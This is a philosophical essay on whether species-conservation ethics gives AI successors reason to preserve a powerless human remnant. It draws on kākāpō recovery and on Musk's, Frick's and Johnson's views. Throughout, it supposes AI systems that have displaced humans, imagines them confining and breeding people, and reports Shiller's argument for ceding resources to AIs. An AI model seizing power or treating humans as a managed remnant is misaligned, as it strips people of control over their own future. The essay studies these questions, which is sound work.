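# Species conservation ethics as a precedent for preserving humanity alongside AI

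## The comparison and the argument it is meant to support

Species conservation ethics is the part of environmental ethics that asks why people should keep other species in existence, and how much they should give up to do so. Environmental ethics became an academic field in the 1970s, and its writing on species mostly concerns what humans should do about plants and animals far weaker than they are. Some people who think about advanced AI now ask whether AI successors would keep humans in existence much as humans keep rare animals. AI successors are AI systems that have taken over from humans as the most capable and powerful agents. The conservation precedent is the argument that the human practice of preserving species bears on how AI successors should, or would, treat humanity. The argument concerns a human remnant, meaning a human population of any size that survives under AI successors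 but has no power and is of no economic use to them.

### A parrot on three islands

The kākāpō, a flightless nocturnal parrot of New Zealand, shows how far the practice can go. Human expansion across the country had made the bird critically endangered by the mid-1900s, according to Live Science's *Rare nocturnal parrots in New Zealand are breeding for the first time in 4 years*. When the government's Department of Conservation began its recovery programme in 1995, 51 birds were left, 20 of them female. On 1 September 2026 there were 325, including 90 chicks from that year's breeding season, according to the department's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026). In its early days, the programme took sixteen years to produce that many chicks.

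These numbers depend on intensive handling. Every kākāpō has carried a radio transmitter since 1990, so staff can count the whole population. The Department of Conservation also moves birds between islands, studies their genetics, diet and diseases, and has run a trial of a bird flu vaccine on them. Kākāpō breed only every two to four years, when the native rimu trees fruit heavily, and sometimes the fruit fails to ripen. That happened in 2026 on Whenua Hou, one of the three islands where the birds breed, and the mothers there needed extra food from people to raise their young. The Otago Daily Times' *Delight as kākāpō population soars to 325* reports that 79 females nested across the three islands and laid 258 eggs, of which 106 hatched. One of those chicks was in a nest on the edge of a 60-metre drop. RNZ's *A clifftop rescue adds to kākāpō chick numbers* (2026) describes how two members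 of the recovery staff spent days tunnelling into the nest from behind and left the birds a safer entrance.

None of this gives New Zealand food, labour or materials. Meridian Energy, an electricity company, supports the programme with money and engineering. It presumably earns some goodwill, but only because people already care about the kākāpō. The bird is close to a pure case of a species that people keep without needing it.

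### Chimpanzees and people

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has drawn the comparison with AI several times. He told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson of his plan for an AI system called TruthGPT in an interview that the Associated Press dates to 13 April 2023 (*Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*, 2023). He said that humanity could decide to hunt down every chimpanzee, but "We're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats" (quoted by ZME Science). He similarly expected an AI that cared about understanding the universe to spare humans because they are an interesting part of it (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*).

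He defended the idea at greater length in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Stripe cofounder John Collison that Ma (2026) reported for *Fortune*. According to the transcript on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel brought up chimpanzees first, as an objection. He said that humans try to understand the universe but have not expanded the chimpanzee's range. Musk answered that people had set up protected zones: "Even though humans could exterminate all chimpanzees, we've chosen not to do so." When Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans too, Musk said he thought that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization. He gave two reasons. The first was that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops, since a planet with people on it is more interesting than a planet of rocks. The second was that eliminating humanity would yield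 only a minuscule number of extra robots and would destroy all the information that humanity carries.

Patel replied that being more interesting than rocks is a low bar. He asked why an AI would settle on people when it could turn the same matter into something more interesting. Musk answered that many copies of one robot add little variety, and Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Musk had already granted that he was talking about probabilities, and he did not think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk does not much mind whether humans survive so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That is a harsh reading, since Musk also called himself "very pro-human" and wanted humans "along for the ride". But he did say that consciousness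 matters most, and that he would count the spread of intelligence as good, "ideally" with human intelligence included.

Musk has also used the apes as a warning. He told the makers of a television programme that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small habitats, cages and zoos, and that even their jungles became something like big cages. Axios, in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, quotes him calling this "one possible outcome for us". So he has drawn comfort from the survival of chimpanzees and alarm from their numbers and living conditions.

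Others have also made the comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, respond to it in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a hope they have heard from other people. They reject it chiefly because they expect AIs to end up with desires unlike human ones.

### Two claims under one comparison

Both the hope and their reply to it concern the predictive version of the conservation precedent, which holds that AI successors would in fact preserve humanity, as people preserve species. The justificatory version holds that AI successors would have good reason to preserve humanity, as people have good reason to preserve species. Either version could be true without the other. A factory owner can have an excellent reason to stop poisoning a river and still keep poisoning it, and a collector can keep the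 last pair of a beetle species alive out of vanity, without a good reason.

The justificatory version is seldom spelled out, and a slogan about chimpanzees hides how much it assumes. In premises it runs as follows.

1. People ought to preserve at least some species that have no use to them.
2. The reason why they ought to do so does not depend on the preservers' being human.
3. A human remnant has the feature that this reason picks out.
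4. AI successors are agents to whom moral reasons apply.
5. Therefore, AI successors ought to preserve a human remnant.

The argument works only if the first three premises rely on the same reason. If someone defends the first premise by the beauty of wild birds and the third by human intelligence, each premise may be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because intelligence was never the reason for saving the birds. The "ought" also depends on the strength of the reason, since a stronger one can override it. New Zealanders may have good reason to save the kākāpō and still be right to stop if the programme began to cause human deaths. The conclusion therefore holds only where the reason for preserving a human remnant outweighs the land and energy it would take from AI successors and any risk it would pose to them.

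Each premise has its own opponents. The kākāpō programme does not prove the first premise, because the fact that people do something doesn't establish that they ought to do it. Someone could regard conservation as a harmless taste, like keeping old steam engines running, and admire the digging on the cliff while denying that anyone had a duty to do it.

The second premise fails when a reason for preservation applies only to particular preservers. The Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō breeding season 2026* (2025) notes that the kākāpō is a taonga, a treasured thing, to Ngāi Tahu, the principal Māori iwi (tribe) of southern New Zealand. This gives Ngāi Tahu a serious reason to protect the bird, and gives a government that has a treaty with them a serious reason to help. An agent with no such tie to the kākāpō does not acquire that reason just by learning that Ngāi Tahu have it. AI successors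 might have their own ties to humanity, which made them, but that would need a separate argument.

Whether the third premise holds depends on which feature of a species gives us reason to preserve it. If the feature is being the only surviving species of a distinctive kind, a remnant human population qualifies about as well as a flightless parrot does. If it is wildness or a role in an ecosystem, the remnant may well not qualify, and a population living in a city under AI supervision almost certainly would not.

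The fourth premise excludes things that have effects but cannot recognise reasons or act on them. A storm that destroys the last nest of a species, for example, does no wrong. AI successors as defined here are agents, so the premise does not exclude them on that ground, but whether they have a reason to preserve humans also depends on what gives an agent a reason. Some philosophers hold that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a desire or commitment the person already has. On that view, an AI successor indifferent to everything connected with humans would have no reason to preserve them, however good the human reason for saving parrots. The justificatory version would then depend on the same fact about motives as the predictive one. If moral reasons instead bind any agent able to understand them, the justificatory version does not depend on that fact.

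The predictive version needs none of the four premises. It does require AI successors to want to preserve humans, or to want something that preserving humans serves, strongly enough that other aims do not crowd it out. Human practice is evidence about human motives. It is evidence about AI motives only if the wish to preserve weaker species comes with intelligence or power as such, or if AI systems would pick it up from the people who built them. If the wish comes instead from something peculiar to human evolution or culture, conservation programmes such as the kākāpō's are not evidence about AI successors that do not share that history.

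### Kinds of value and moral standing

The motive Musk offers, curiosity, would give humanity instrumental rather than final value. A thing has instrumental value when it is worth having as a means to something else, as bees are to a grower whose orchard they pollinate. It has final value when it is worth having for its own sake. Someone who thinks the kākāpō should go on existing even if no one ever saw one or learnt from one credits the species with final value. (Whether humanity as a species also has final value is a separate question.) An AI that kept people because watching them taught it about the universe would value them as the grower values the bees. Patel's objection would then fully apply, because anything valuable only as a source of interest can be replaced by a better source. Musk's remark to Carlson that people are glad chimpanzees exist therefore fits poorly with his theory,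 since one can be glad of that without learning anything from them.

Final value is also different from moral considerability. A thing is morally considerable if its interests must be taken into account for its own sake. A dog is morally considerable if its pain is a reason not to kick it, whatever its owner feels. A painting may have final value without being morally considerable, because nothing goes well or badly for the painting itself. Burning it may be wrong, but not because the painting is wronged. The difference matters for species because it is far from obvious that a species, as opposed to the animals in it, has interests.

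Philosophers disagree about this. Holism is the view that wholes such as species and ecosystems matter morally in themselves, and individualism is the view that only individual beings do. Suppose that goats on an island are eating the last plants of a species found nowhere else. A holist can count the loss of the species as bad in itself, and may favour shooting the goats to prevent it. An individualist considers how much the goats would suffer and whether any individual beings would be worse off without the plant. If there are none, the individualist has nothing to weigh against that suffering. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold, whose essay on the "land ethic" appeared in 1949, judged actions by their effects on the whole community of living things, and later holists have built on his work. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher best known for his work on animals, is an individualist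 who bases moral standing on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

### Three questions for every reason

People have defended the preservation of species on many grounds, and the conservation precedent is only as good as the particular ground that someone puts into its first premise. Three questions test each of them:

- Does the reason depend on who does the preserving?
- Does a human remnant have the feature that the reason picks out?
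- How many people would the reason protect, and in what condition?

The first two questions correspond to the second and third premises. The third question has no corresponding premise, because the argument's conclusion is only that AI successors ought to preserve a human remnant, and a remnant can by definition be any size. Yet this question may matter most to the people concerned, as Musk's two uses of the apes illustrate.

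Kākāpō management shows why the answer can vary so much. The Department of Conservation's plans for the 2026 season, described in *Kākāpō breeding season officially underway* (2026), gave priority to checking genetically valuable eggs and chicks. A chick with common genes loses as much by dying as a chick with rare ones, so the ranking makes sense only as a way to serve the species. It rests on a species-level reason, meaning a reason to keep a species in existence that is not a reason to benefit any particular member. Such a reason could be fully satisfied even if most members of the species went without protection.

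The condition of a surviving species can vary as widely as its numbers. Hand-rearing kept some kākāpō alive but left them attached to people instead of to other kākāpō. One of them, Sirocco, tried to mate with a visiting zoologist's head, according to Live Science. The programme's managers now want populations that are "thriving, not just surviving", and in 2026 they cut back on feeding and nest checks and decided to leave a few chicks without names, as a sign that people will one day stop managing each bird. The aim of preventing extinction did not by itself require them to want this, since the kākāpō was already safe from immediate extinction as a few hundred birds on three islands, each wearing a transmitter.

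## Whether a species has interests of its own

The death of the last kākāpō would be bad for that bird, and it may also be bad for the species. If so, people could owe protection to the species itself, much as they can owe it to an animal, and AI successors could owe the same to *Homo sapiens*. These duties could exist only if a species can itself fare well or badly.

### Species as individuals

On the traditional view, a species is a class, and anything with the right features belongs to it. Nothing can harm a class. Erasing every triangle on a blackboard, for example, does not harm the class of triangles.

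The biologist Michael Ghiselin took a different view in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), arguing that a species is an individual in the logician's sense, a particular thing. He thought biologists had confused this with the everyday sense, in which "individual" means a single organism. On his view, the name of a species is a proper name, like "Wellington". The species has no instances or defining properties, and each organism is a part of it, not a member. Ghiselin compared species to firms, which continue to exist as their staff come and go. According to *What is an individual*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, this view implies that humanoids on a distant planet would not be *Homo sapiens* even if they matched us biologically in every detail, whereas a gold atom is gold anywhere in the universe.

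David Hull, a philosopher of biology, supported the thesis that species are individuals by arguing that they evolve, split, bud off new species and go extinct, which timeless classes do not. Ghiselin later described the thesis as the majority view, though not without controversy. Quarfood (1999), in *The individuality of species*, holds that we can think of species as individuals but don't have to. The thesis matters here because an individual, unlike a class, can at least be damaged or destroyed.

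### Johnson's argument for the interests of humanity

The Australian philosopher Lawrence Johnson built on this thesis to solve a problem about future people. Almost everything we do changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. If we ruin the soil, the people who go hungry in two hundred years will be people who would never have existed had we farmed carefully, so we have made none of them worse off. If an act matters morally only when it makes some particular person's life better or worse, we have done nothing wrong. Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, finds this conclusion absurd. He proposes that ruining the soil harms humanity, which exists now and which he had already described in *Humanity, Holism, and Environmental Ethics* (1983) as an ongoing entity with interests of its own.

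*On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species* (2006), a critique by the philosophers Ronald Sandler and Judith Crane, divides Lawrence Johnson's argument that species have interests of their own into three stages.

The first stage concludes that *Homo sapiens* has interests. Johnson defines a living entity as an ongoing process that takes in energy, passes it on in degraded form, and uses many feedback systems to stay within a range of states that help it continue. He thinks species meet this definition, as organisms do. Any living entity, he says, has an interest in whatever helps it function coherently and effectively as the particular process it is. A species' interests are also more than the sum of its members' interests, just as a person's good is more than the sum of what is good for each of her cells. For instance, predators may keep a deer species healthy even though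 they kill many deer.

The second stage of Johnson's argument is meant to show that these interests matter morally. He argues that how I treat myself may be a question of prudence, but how I treat *Homo sapiens* is a moral question because the species is distinct from me. He does not think it matters that a species lacks consciousness. Slander wrongs a person who never hears of it, so some interests count morally even though they never affect anyone's awareness. Finally, he appeals to virtue, speculating that someone indifferent to humanity's prospects does not have a fully healthy character.

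In the third stage, Johnson returns to future people, whom he regards as later parts of humanity, a living thing that exists today. A teenager who smokes may harm the adult she will become, even though nobody yet knows what that adult will be like. He argues that we can likewise harm humanity's future without knowing who will belong to it.

### Sandler and Crane's reply

Sandler and Crane accept that species are individuals, but point out that rocks, pretzels and Styrofoam cups are individuals too, and that none of these has interests that count morally. The first stage therefore depends on the claim that a species is alive, and species differ from organisms in ways that weaken this claim. An organism's parts depend closely on one another, whereas a few rats taken to an island can found a new population while the rest of the species continues without them. An organism also keeps one genotype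 for life, which limits what it can become, whereas a species can evolve in indefinitely many directions and so has no fixed range of states to stay within. One can loosen the definition of "living" until species satisfy it, but the looser the definition, the less reason there is to think that everything living has interests.

This contrast between organisms and species may be too sharp. The human body contains many kinds of bacteria, which help run its digestion and immune system, so organisms are less self-contained than they look. But Sandler and Crane claim only a difference of degree, and even someone who denies that difference must explain what a species has an interest in.

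Sandler and Crane ask what a species could have an interest in. They suggest looking at the kind of thing a species is, namely a set of organisms, related by descent and mating, that propagates itself and adapts. Such a thing functions better the longer it lasts, the more numerous it is and the more readily it adapts. They conclude that if a species has interests at all, they most plausibly consist in whatever serves these three ends. They rule out an interest in keeping its present traits, because a species that stays the same while its surroundings change may die out. A species can achieve all three ends while most of its members lead miserable lives.

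Sandler and Crane's objection to the second stage starts from the philosopher Paul Taylor's distinction between whether something, such as an oak, has interests and whether we ought to care about them. Johnson's contrast between prudence and morality assumes that *Homo sapiens* is among the things we ought to care about, which is what he set out to prove. The slander example doesn't fill the gap, because the slandered person already counts morally, and that is why her unnoticed interests count. Sandler and Crane find the appeal to virtue more promising, since they think respect for life is a virtue. But the thinner the sense in which a species is alive, the less plausible it is that good character requires respect for its life. Johnson speaks of respecting the "quality and richness of life", but a species has no experiences, so it has no felt quality of life to respect.

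The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics says that species are alive only in a metaphorical sense. It also doubts that being alive matters morally, because it holds that only beings with experiences can be harmed or benefited in a way that counts. This second claim is stronger than is needed to answer Johnson, and it would deny morally relevant interests to the oak as well as to species.

Even if *Homo sapiens* did count morally, the third stage would not follow. Someone can care about a friend without caring about the welfare of the cells that will make up the friend's body in ten years. On Johnson's view, future people are to humanity what those cells are to the friend. Sandler and Crane also warn against confusing the good of a wolf with the good of the wolf species, *Canis lupus*. Running with a pack and avoiding injury are good for a wolf but not for the species, which has no pack or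 body.

They add that the argument doesn't depend on any special property of human beings. If it works for *Homo sapiens*, it also works for *Canis lupus* and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and each future bacterium has the same claim to concern as each future person. Since there may be trillions of species, they expect human interests to be outweighed almost every time. This assumes that claims add up across species. Johnson, who rejects utilitarian sums, could deny that, but he would still have to explain why humanity should count for more than *E. coli*.

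### How Johnson could answer

His answer, according to a 1992 review of *A Morally Deep World*, the book in which he set out his ethics at length, is that lives and systems have value in proportion to the interests within them. The wolf species could then count for more than a bacterial one, and humanity for more than either. But this helps only if humanity's interests are greater. If a species' interests are in duration, numbers and adaptability, *E. coli* has at least as much at stake as we do, and there are far more bacteria than people.

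Johnson's best response is therefore to reject that short list. Sandler and Crane note that, in the same book, Johnson holds that a species also has an interest in fulfilling its nature in its individual members. He supports this with the Epsilons of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, people deliberately stunted in body and mind. An Epsilon's life is slightly worth living, and he could not have existed in any other condition, so his makers have not made him worse off. Johnson still thinks they did wrong, because they debased humanity as a whole.

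Many readers will agree that they have done wrong. It is less clear why the wrong must be a harm to the species, which might last longer with Epsilons than without them. Perhaps it is wrong to create stunted people when one could have created healthy ones, even if nothing that already exists is worse off as a result. In that case, the example is evidence against the principle that made future people a puzzle, and does not support the claim that species have interests.

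Johnson could instead appeal to adaptability. Humans cope with change much more by learning and inventing than by evolving, and a population of Epsilons would presumably learn and invent poorly. The adaptability of *Homo sapiens* may therefore require that people have some education and some freedom to experiment. This argument seems better than the appeal to debasement because it starts from an interest that Sandler and Crane already allow. But it makes people's welfare a means to the survival of the species, and it protects them only while the species has to rely on their ingenuity.

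Later work has not produced an account of species interests that protects a species' members more securely. In *A Life-Centered Approach to Bioethics*, Johnson kept his definition of life and held that a living thing's good is to function well as the sort of being it is. This leaves open what functioning well means for a species. He also argued that a human embryo, though alive, lacks the moral status of an actual person. If moral status depends on personhood in this way, the species *Homo sapiens*, which is not a person, might count for less than any one person.

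The philosopher Ian Smith gives the fullest later defence in *The Intrinsic Value of Endangered Species* (2016). He argues that a species has value because it can flourish, and that it flourishes when its organisms keep reproducing successfully and it avoids extinction. Smith spends a chapter on Johnson's account before setting out his own, which is clearer about what is good for a species. But it requires only continued reproduction and survival, so a population whose members all lived in misery could meet both conditions.

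### Serving the species and failing its members

If a species had morally considerable interests, any agent able to respond to moral reasons would have a reason to respect them, and the justificatory version of the conservation precedent would not depend on who does the preserving. Johnson's argument does not establish that independence, because its second stage relies mainly on an appeal to virtue, and he says it is a contingent truth about humans that a sound character must affirm life. He criticises indifference to a process "of which we are a part", but AI successors are not part of *Homo sapiens* and might function perfectly well without affirming its life. A defender would need a ground for the second stage that does not depend on what is healthy for human beings.

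A small surviving human population would still have the feature the argument relies on, since it would be the same species with fewer members. But AI successors who took the argument seriously would have equal obligations to other species, many of which humans have driven towards extinction. Equal concern for all species might lead these successors to keep human numbers low.

Suppose AI systems gave special weight to *Homo sapiens* and set out to serve its interests as Sandler and Crane describe them. They might keep ten billion people, more than are alive today, in closed settlements on every continent, so that no single disaster could kill them all. They might assign partners to keep genetic variety high, and treat despair only when it lowered the birth rate. The species could become longer-lasting, more numerous and more adaptable than it is now. People's freedom to invent things helps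 the species adapt, but that would no longer protect anyone's freedom, because the AI systems would do the inventing. If people gradually evolved to tolerate confinement, the species would be adapting to its environment, which is part of what functioning well means for a species.

The problem Johnson set out to solve would return in these settlements. After a few generations, everyone in them would owe their existence to the breeding plan, so as long as their lives were even slightly worth living, the plan would not have made any of them worse off. Johnson appealed to humanity's interests so that an act like this would still harm something, but the plan would serve those interests on all three counts. The inhabitants could still object that, now that they exist, they would be better off if someone let them out. That objection rests on their interests as individuals, which they would have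 whether or not *Homo sapiens* had any.

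## Final value of species and of humanity

Like a painting, a species may have final value even if it has no interests of its own. A thing's qualities can make it fitting to protect it and to regret its loss, whether or not that benefits anybody.

Final value can also depend on what else the world contains. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns suggests in *‘Humanity’* that the Great Sphinx of Giza may be so valuable because there is only one. If so, building a second Sphinx would reduce the value of the first, even if the first didn't change physically. Conservationists care about rarity in much the same way, and a parrot's rarity depends on how many others of its kind exist.

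### The last man

*Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, by the philosopher Richard Routley (1973), contains the best-known argument that natural things have value apart from their use to people. Routley imagined the last man alive after the collapse of the world system, who destroys every animal and plant he can. We can suppose he does so painlessly. Nobody else exists or ever will, so he harms no other person. Routley took traditional Western ethics to let people do as they wish so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves, and such an ethic has to permit the destruction. Most people who hear the story think the man does wrong. Routley concluded that ethics must recognise value in nonhuman things, including things that cannot feel.

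Roger Lamb's *The Last Man* examines what the example shows and what it doesn't. Some caution is justified because the man kills animals, so an individualist such as Singer can object on the animals' behalf without mentioning species. To isolate the value of a species, suppose that only plants are left besides the man, and that before he dies he fells either a common tree or the last tree of its kind. If felling the last one is worse, the difference cannot come from any person or animal, or from the tree's being alive, since the common tree was alive too.

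Even then, we may be judging the man, who must be spiteful or callous to spend his last hour like that. So suppose lightning destroys the rare tree instead. Anyone who still thinks something bad has happened is attributing value to what was lost. G. E. Moore had earlier asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody would ever see, one exceedingly beautiful and the other as ugly as they could conceive. He thought we had reason to favour the beautiful one. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, finds no moral difference between Moore's worlds, because he thinks only experience gives a world moral significance. It is hard to see what could move someone from one of these positions to the other.

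The last man also destroys things that would have survived if he had left them alone. Many people who condemn him would not blame him for failing to water a rare tree in a drought. AI successors that killed off a human remnant would be acting as he does. But if they instead took the farmland for other uses and declined to supply food, the example would be weaker evidence about whether they did wrong.

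### Species and works of art

If the loss of a species is bad even when it harms nobody, the value lost may belong to its individual plants or animals rather than to the species itself. In *Why Preserve Species?* (1980), Robert Elliot asked whether preserving species has value beyond its consequences for their individual members. One argument he examined treats species as aesthetic objects.

In *Why Do Species Matter?* (1981), Lilly-Marlene Russow accepted that comparison but attributed the beauty to individual animals. When people admire tigers, she argued, they admire the grace of the particular tigers they meet, not that of the species *Panthera tigris*. She explained the special concern for endangered species by how seldom we get to meet their members.

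Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen argue in *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), an essay for the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), that rare encounters cannot fully explain why endangered animals seem to have a special value. A wolverine is hard to find although its species is abundant. If we were equally unlikely to see a wolverine and some endangered animal, the endangered one would still seem to have a special value. They also point out that a piece of music can be beautiful in ways its separate notes are not, and that a flock of starlings can be graceful as a flock. Nobody can see a whole species at once, but we call the moon beautiful without seeing its whole surface at once. On their account, we appreciate a species by watching its members as parts of it, for example when they court or raise young. When few members are left, each is a larger part of the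 whole, and seeing one is like hearing the last notes of a performance.

Elliott Sober also suggested, in *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986), that environmentalists value species much as people value works of art. He doubted that anything's interests or welfare could justify their concern for species. Rarity and original setting affect a fresco's value, which doesn't depend on what is good for the fresco.

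Hettinger (2010), in *Animal Beauty, Ethics, and Environmental Preservation*, argues that beauty is an important value and a legitimate ground for treating animals differently, even though it may seem too slight a reason for something as costly as preservation. But *The Problem of Value in an Ethics of Speices* (2009), a blog essay on this debate, raises the objection that Russow's account leaves out species that people find ugly or dull. AI successors might find humans dull. If they took no pleasure in meeting people, they would have much less reason on Russow's view to preserve any. On Odenbaugh and Tenen's view, they could still have a reason if humanity is beautiful whether or not they enjoy it. But each survivor would become more moving to watch as the human population fell, which gives successors little reason to let it recover.

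### A more varied world

In *The Value of Endangered Species* (2001), Ben Bradley proposed a reason to value species that applies to ugly ones too. A dab of brown paint may be worth nothing alone and still help make a painting valuable, as a part of it rather than a means to it. Bradley called this contributory value. He combined it with a principle from the philosopher Franz Brentano: other things being equal, a combination of different things is better than a combination of similar ones. As *The Problem of Value in an Ethics of Species* summarises it, each species adds value to the world by making it more varied. Losing the last alligators would be worse if they were also the last reptiles. If a new species later replaced a lost one, the world would still have been worse in the meantime.

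The same essay points out that Bradley defends the value of variety mainly by its intuitive appeal. He also needs to explain why biological variety should matter morally when the variety in a sweet shop doesn't. Livermore can answer this because he values only diversity of experience. In one of his examples, a society can settle other solar systems with ships of about a million people each, using the same set of embryos for every ship or a different set for each. Copying the embryos would allow more ships and produce more total well-being. Livermore still thinks the greater range of lives is a reason to prefer fewer colonies with different embryos.

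This reason can apply to a nonhuman preserver, and a human remnant could easily have the feature on which the reason depends. Thomas Aquinas held that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone. Similarly, a world of AI successors might be better with some humans in it than with a few more AI successors, however superior the successors were.

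But this holds only if other things are equal, and AI successors might use the same resources to make many new kinds of mind, as Patel pointed out to Musk. Variety would then count against keeping the humans. If variety did favour keeping them, a small population might be enough on Bradley's account, since a few thousand people represent the species as well as billions do. Livermore's version requires more, because a few thousand people leading nearly identical lives would add little diversity of experience. He also counts well-being, so misery would weigh against any arrangement that produced it.

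### Frick on the survival of humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) applies the idea of final value to humanity. He contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that, all else equal, we should maximize the number of happy lives ever lived. Many people reject this because they think that creating an extra person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. John Broome has objected that such neutrality is greedy, because adding a person could cancel out the badness of a harm to somebody else. Anyone who shares the intuition needs another reason to mind if people stopped having children. Frick's second reason is that humanity itself has final value, and the appropriate response to that value is to sustain humanity into the future.

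In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) reports that Frick compares humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Frick argues that one can cherish or protect a thing without wanting more instances of it. Someone who values the Welsh language, for example, wants people to go on speaking it but need not want there to be more languages. In the same way, he argues, the reason to prolong humanity is not a reason to make it more numerous at any one time. Finneron-Burns quotes his account of what makes humanity special: its capacities for complex language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and he allows that very bad lives could defeat the reason to sustain it.

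He also imagines human generations that follow one another without knowing that earlier ones existed, so each has to start from nothing. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. AI successors who raised people in ignorance of humanity's past, however kindly, would therefore fall short of what Frick's reason requires. That reason requires far more than the interests in duration, numbers and adaptability that Sandler and Crane granted a species.

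If Frick is right, any agent that can recognise final value, human or not, has reason to sustain humanity. But the kākāpō programme does little to support this claim, because even if the bird and humanity both have final value, they have it on different grounds. Frick values humanity partly for its sense of history, which is not why people save the kākāpō.

### How long, and how many

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman doubts that it matters from an impersonal standpoint when humanity ends. Toby Handfield takes up his argument in *A good exit*. The stars will eventually go out, so the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later. Lenman compares people's dismay at the thought of being the last generation to that of a couple who planned on having children and find they can't. That loss is real, but some generation will suffer it whenever the end comes. An early end also differs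 from the death of a child, who misses the later stages of a normal human life, because a species has no normal course of life to complete. Whether today belongs to humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how much longer humanity lasts.

Handfield tests the value of longevity by comparing two possible histories of humanity. In one, the population quickly grows to about the size of New York City's and then dies out fairly soon. In the other, a population about the size of that of Swindon, an English town, lasts much longer. Every life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other, and neither population comes to a horrible end. The histories differ only in whether the lives are bunched together or spread out in time. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history and concludes that longevity has no intrinsic value for a species.

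Frick could agree that neither history is better. Handfield compares complete histories, whereas Frick asks how agents should respond to something valuable that already exists and could continue. An art restorer may have no opinion on whether the universe is better if a fresco lasts nine hundred years instead of six hundred. She still has reason to stop the fresco from flaking, even though it will eventually crumble anyway. But this defence does not show that earlier extinction makes the world worse, so it would not persuade AI successors who cared only about which complete history was best.

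Successors who did accept Frick's reason would have grounds to favour Swindon if resources were short, because a town with a long future would do more to prolong humanity than a great city with a short one. Handfield stipulates that people in his small population live as well as the others. A real population of that size might struggle to keep up its own sciences or orchestras. Frick's concern for flourishing would then be a reason to keep a larger population, but it would not require nearly as many people as are alive today.

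Handfield's own view is that the most powerful reasons to prolong the species belong to particular generations. He writes the well-being of generation *i*, in a history of *n* generations, as

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here pᵢ represents the private goods that the generation both produces and enjoys, and sᵢ(n) represents the shared goods it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Having children raises *n* and so normally increases the shared goods of the people already alive. But if the children's lives are so full of pain that their private goods are very negative, their parents may gain while the world as a whole becomes worse. Handfield expects such a conflict eventually, because conditions in a dying universe will be grim for everyone.

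On this account, the last humans would have a strong reason to want successors, though not necessarily human ones. Handfield says that later achievements can benefit us without coming from members of our species, provided they are culturally continuous with ours. AI successors who finished our cathedrals and continued our sciences might satisfy that condition even if no humans survived.

### A forest and three kinds of survival

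Finneron-Burns finds an ambiguity in Frick's claim that valuing a thing does not commit us to making more of it. The claim fits the Sphinx, which can last without a second Sphinx. But humans die, so if the valuable things are individual humans, we could respect their value, make no more of them, and let humanity disappear. Frick has told her he does not intend this. She compares humanity to a forest. Someone who wants a forest to last need not plant other forests, but must replace its trees as they die. The comparison repairs Frick's argument with little change, since he can say that the valuable thing is humanity as a whole, but it doesn't settle how many people humanity needs.

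She then describes three futures in which *Homo sapiens* survives and asks whether humanity has survived too. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves so few people, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can barely meet their needs and cannot rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, a disease leaves everyone unable to reason, which ends complex language, art and science. In a variant, people lose their intelligence by becoming too dependent on technology. In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has gone extinct in all three.

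That is an odd thing to say of a world containing billions of suffering people. It seems more natural to say that humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has lost much of what made it worth prolonging. Either way, AI successors could not satisfy Frick's reason by keeping humans in any of these conditions. The variant of the Stupid Virus matters especially because successors could cause it out of kindness, by doing people's thinking for them until nobody could think unaided. If the people in Hell on Earth could still recover, a reason to sustain a flourishing humanity would be a reason to help them rather than kill them.

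In Hell on Earth, all future lives would be miserable. Fanciullo says extinction would then be better, and Frick can agree. Fanciullo next imagines a series of cases. In the first, all future lives fall just short of being worth living. The lives are then improved one at a time until all are just worth living. If humanity's final value has any weight, it should make survival better than extinction somewhere in this series while the bad lives still outweigh the good. Frick would then have to favour continuing a humanity whose lives are bad on balance. Frick could avoid this by counting the final value only once the balance is positive, but Fanciullo thinks this restriction would be arbitrary. Fanciullo prefers the view that only the welfare of future lives gives us reason to prevent extinction.

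Frick could accept the first result where the shortfall in welfare is tiny. People who think great art is worth some unhappiness already believe something similar. Fanciullo's preferred view would also do little to protect a human remnant, since it gives no special weight to human lives. Finneron-Burns reports Derek Shiller's argument that if AI systems would live significantly better lives than we do, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources.

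### AI successors as the heirs of humanity

Frick's account faces a similar problem of replacement. AI successors might reason, make music, do science, respond to moral reasons and remember the past. If humanity is valuable because of these capacities, AI successors could preserve that value without preserving any humans. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on threats to humanity's survival, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, who works on the same subject, would extend the term to any new kinds of moral agents we create. On these definitions, AI successors could sustain humanity by preserving themselves. Having these capacities would not, however, make AI a substitute for the kākāpō, a flightless nocturnal parrot.

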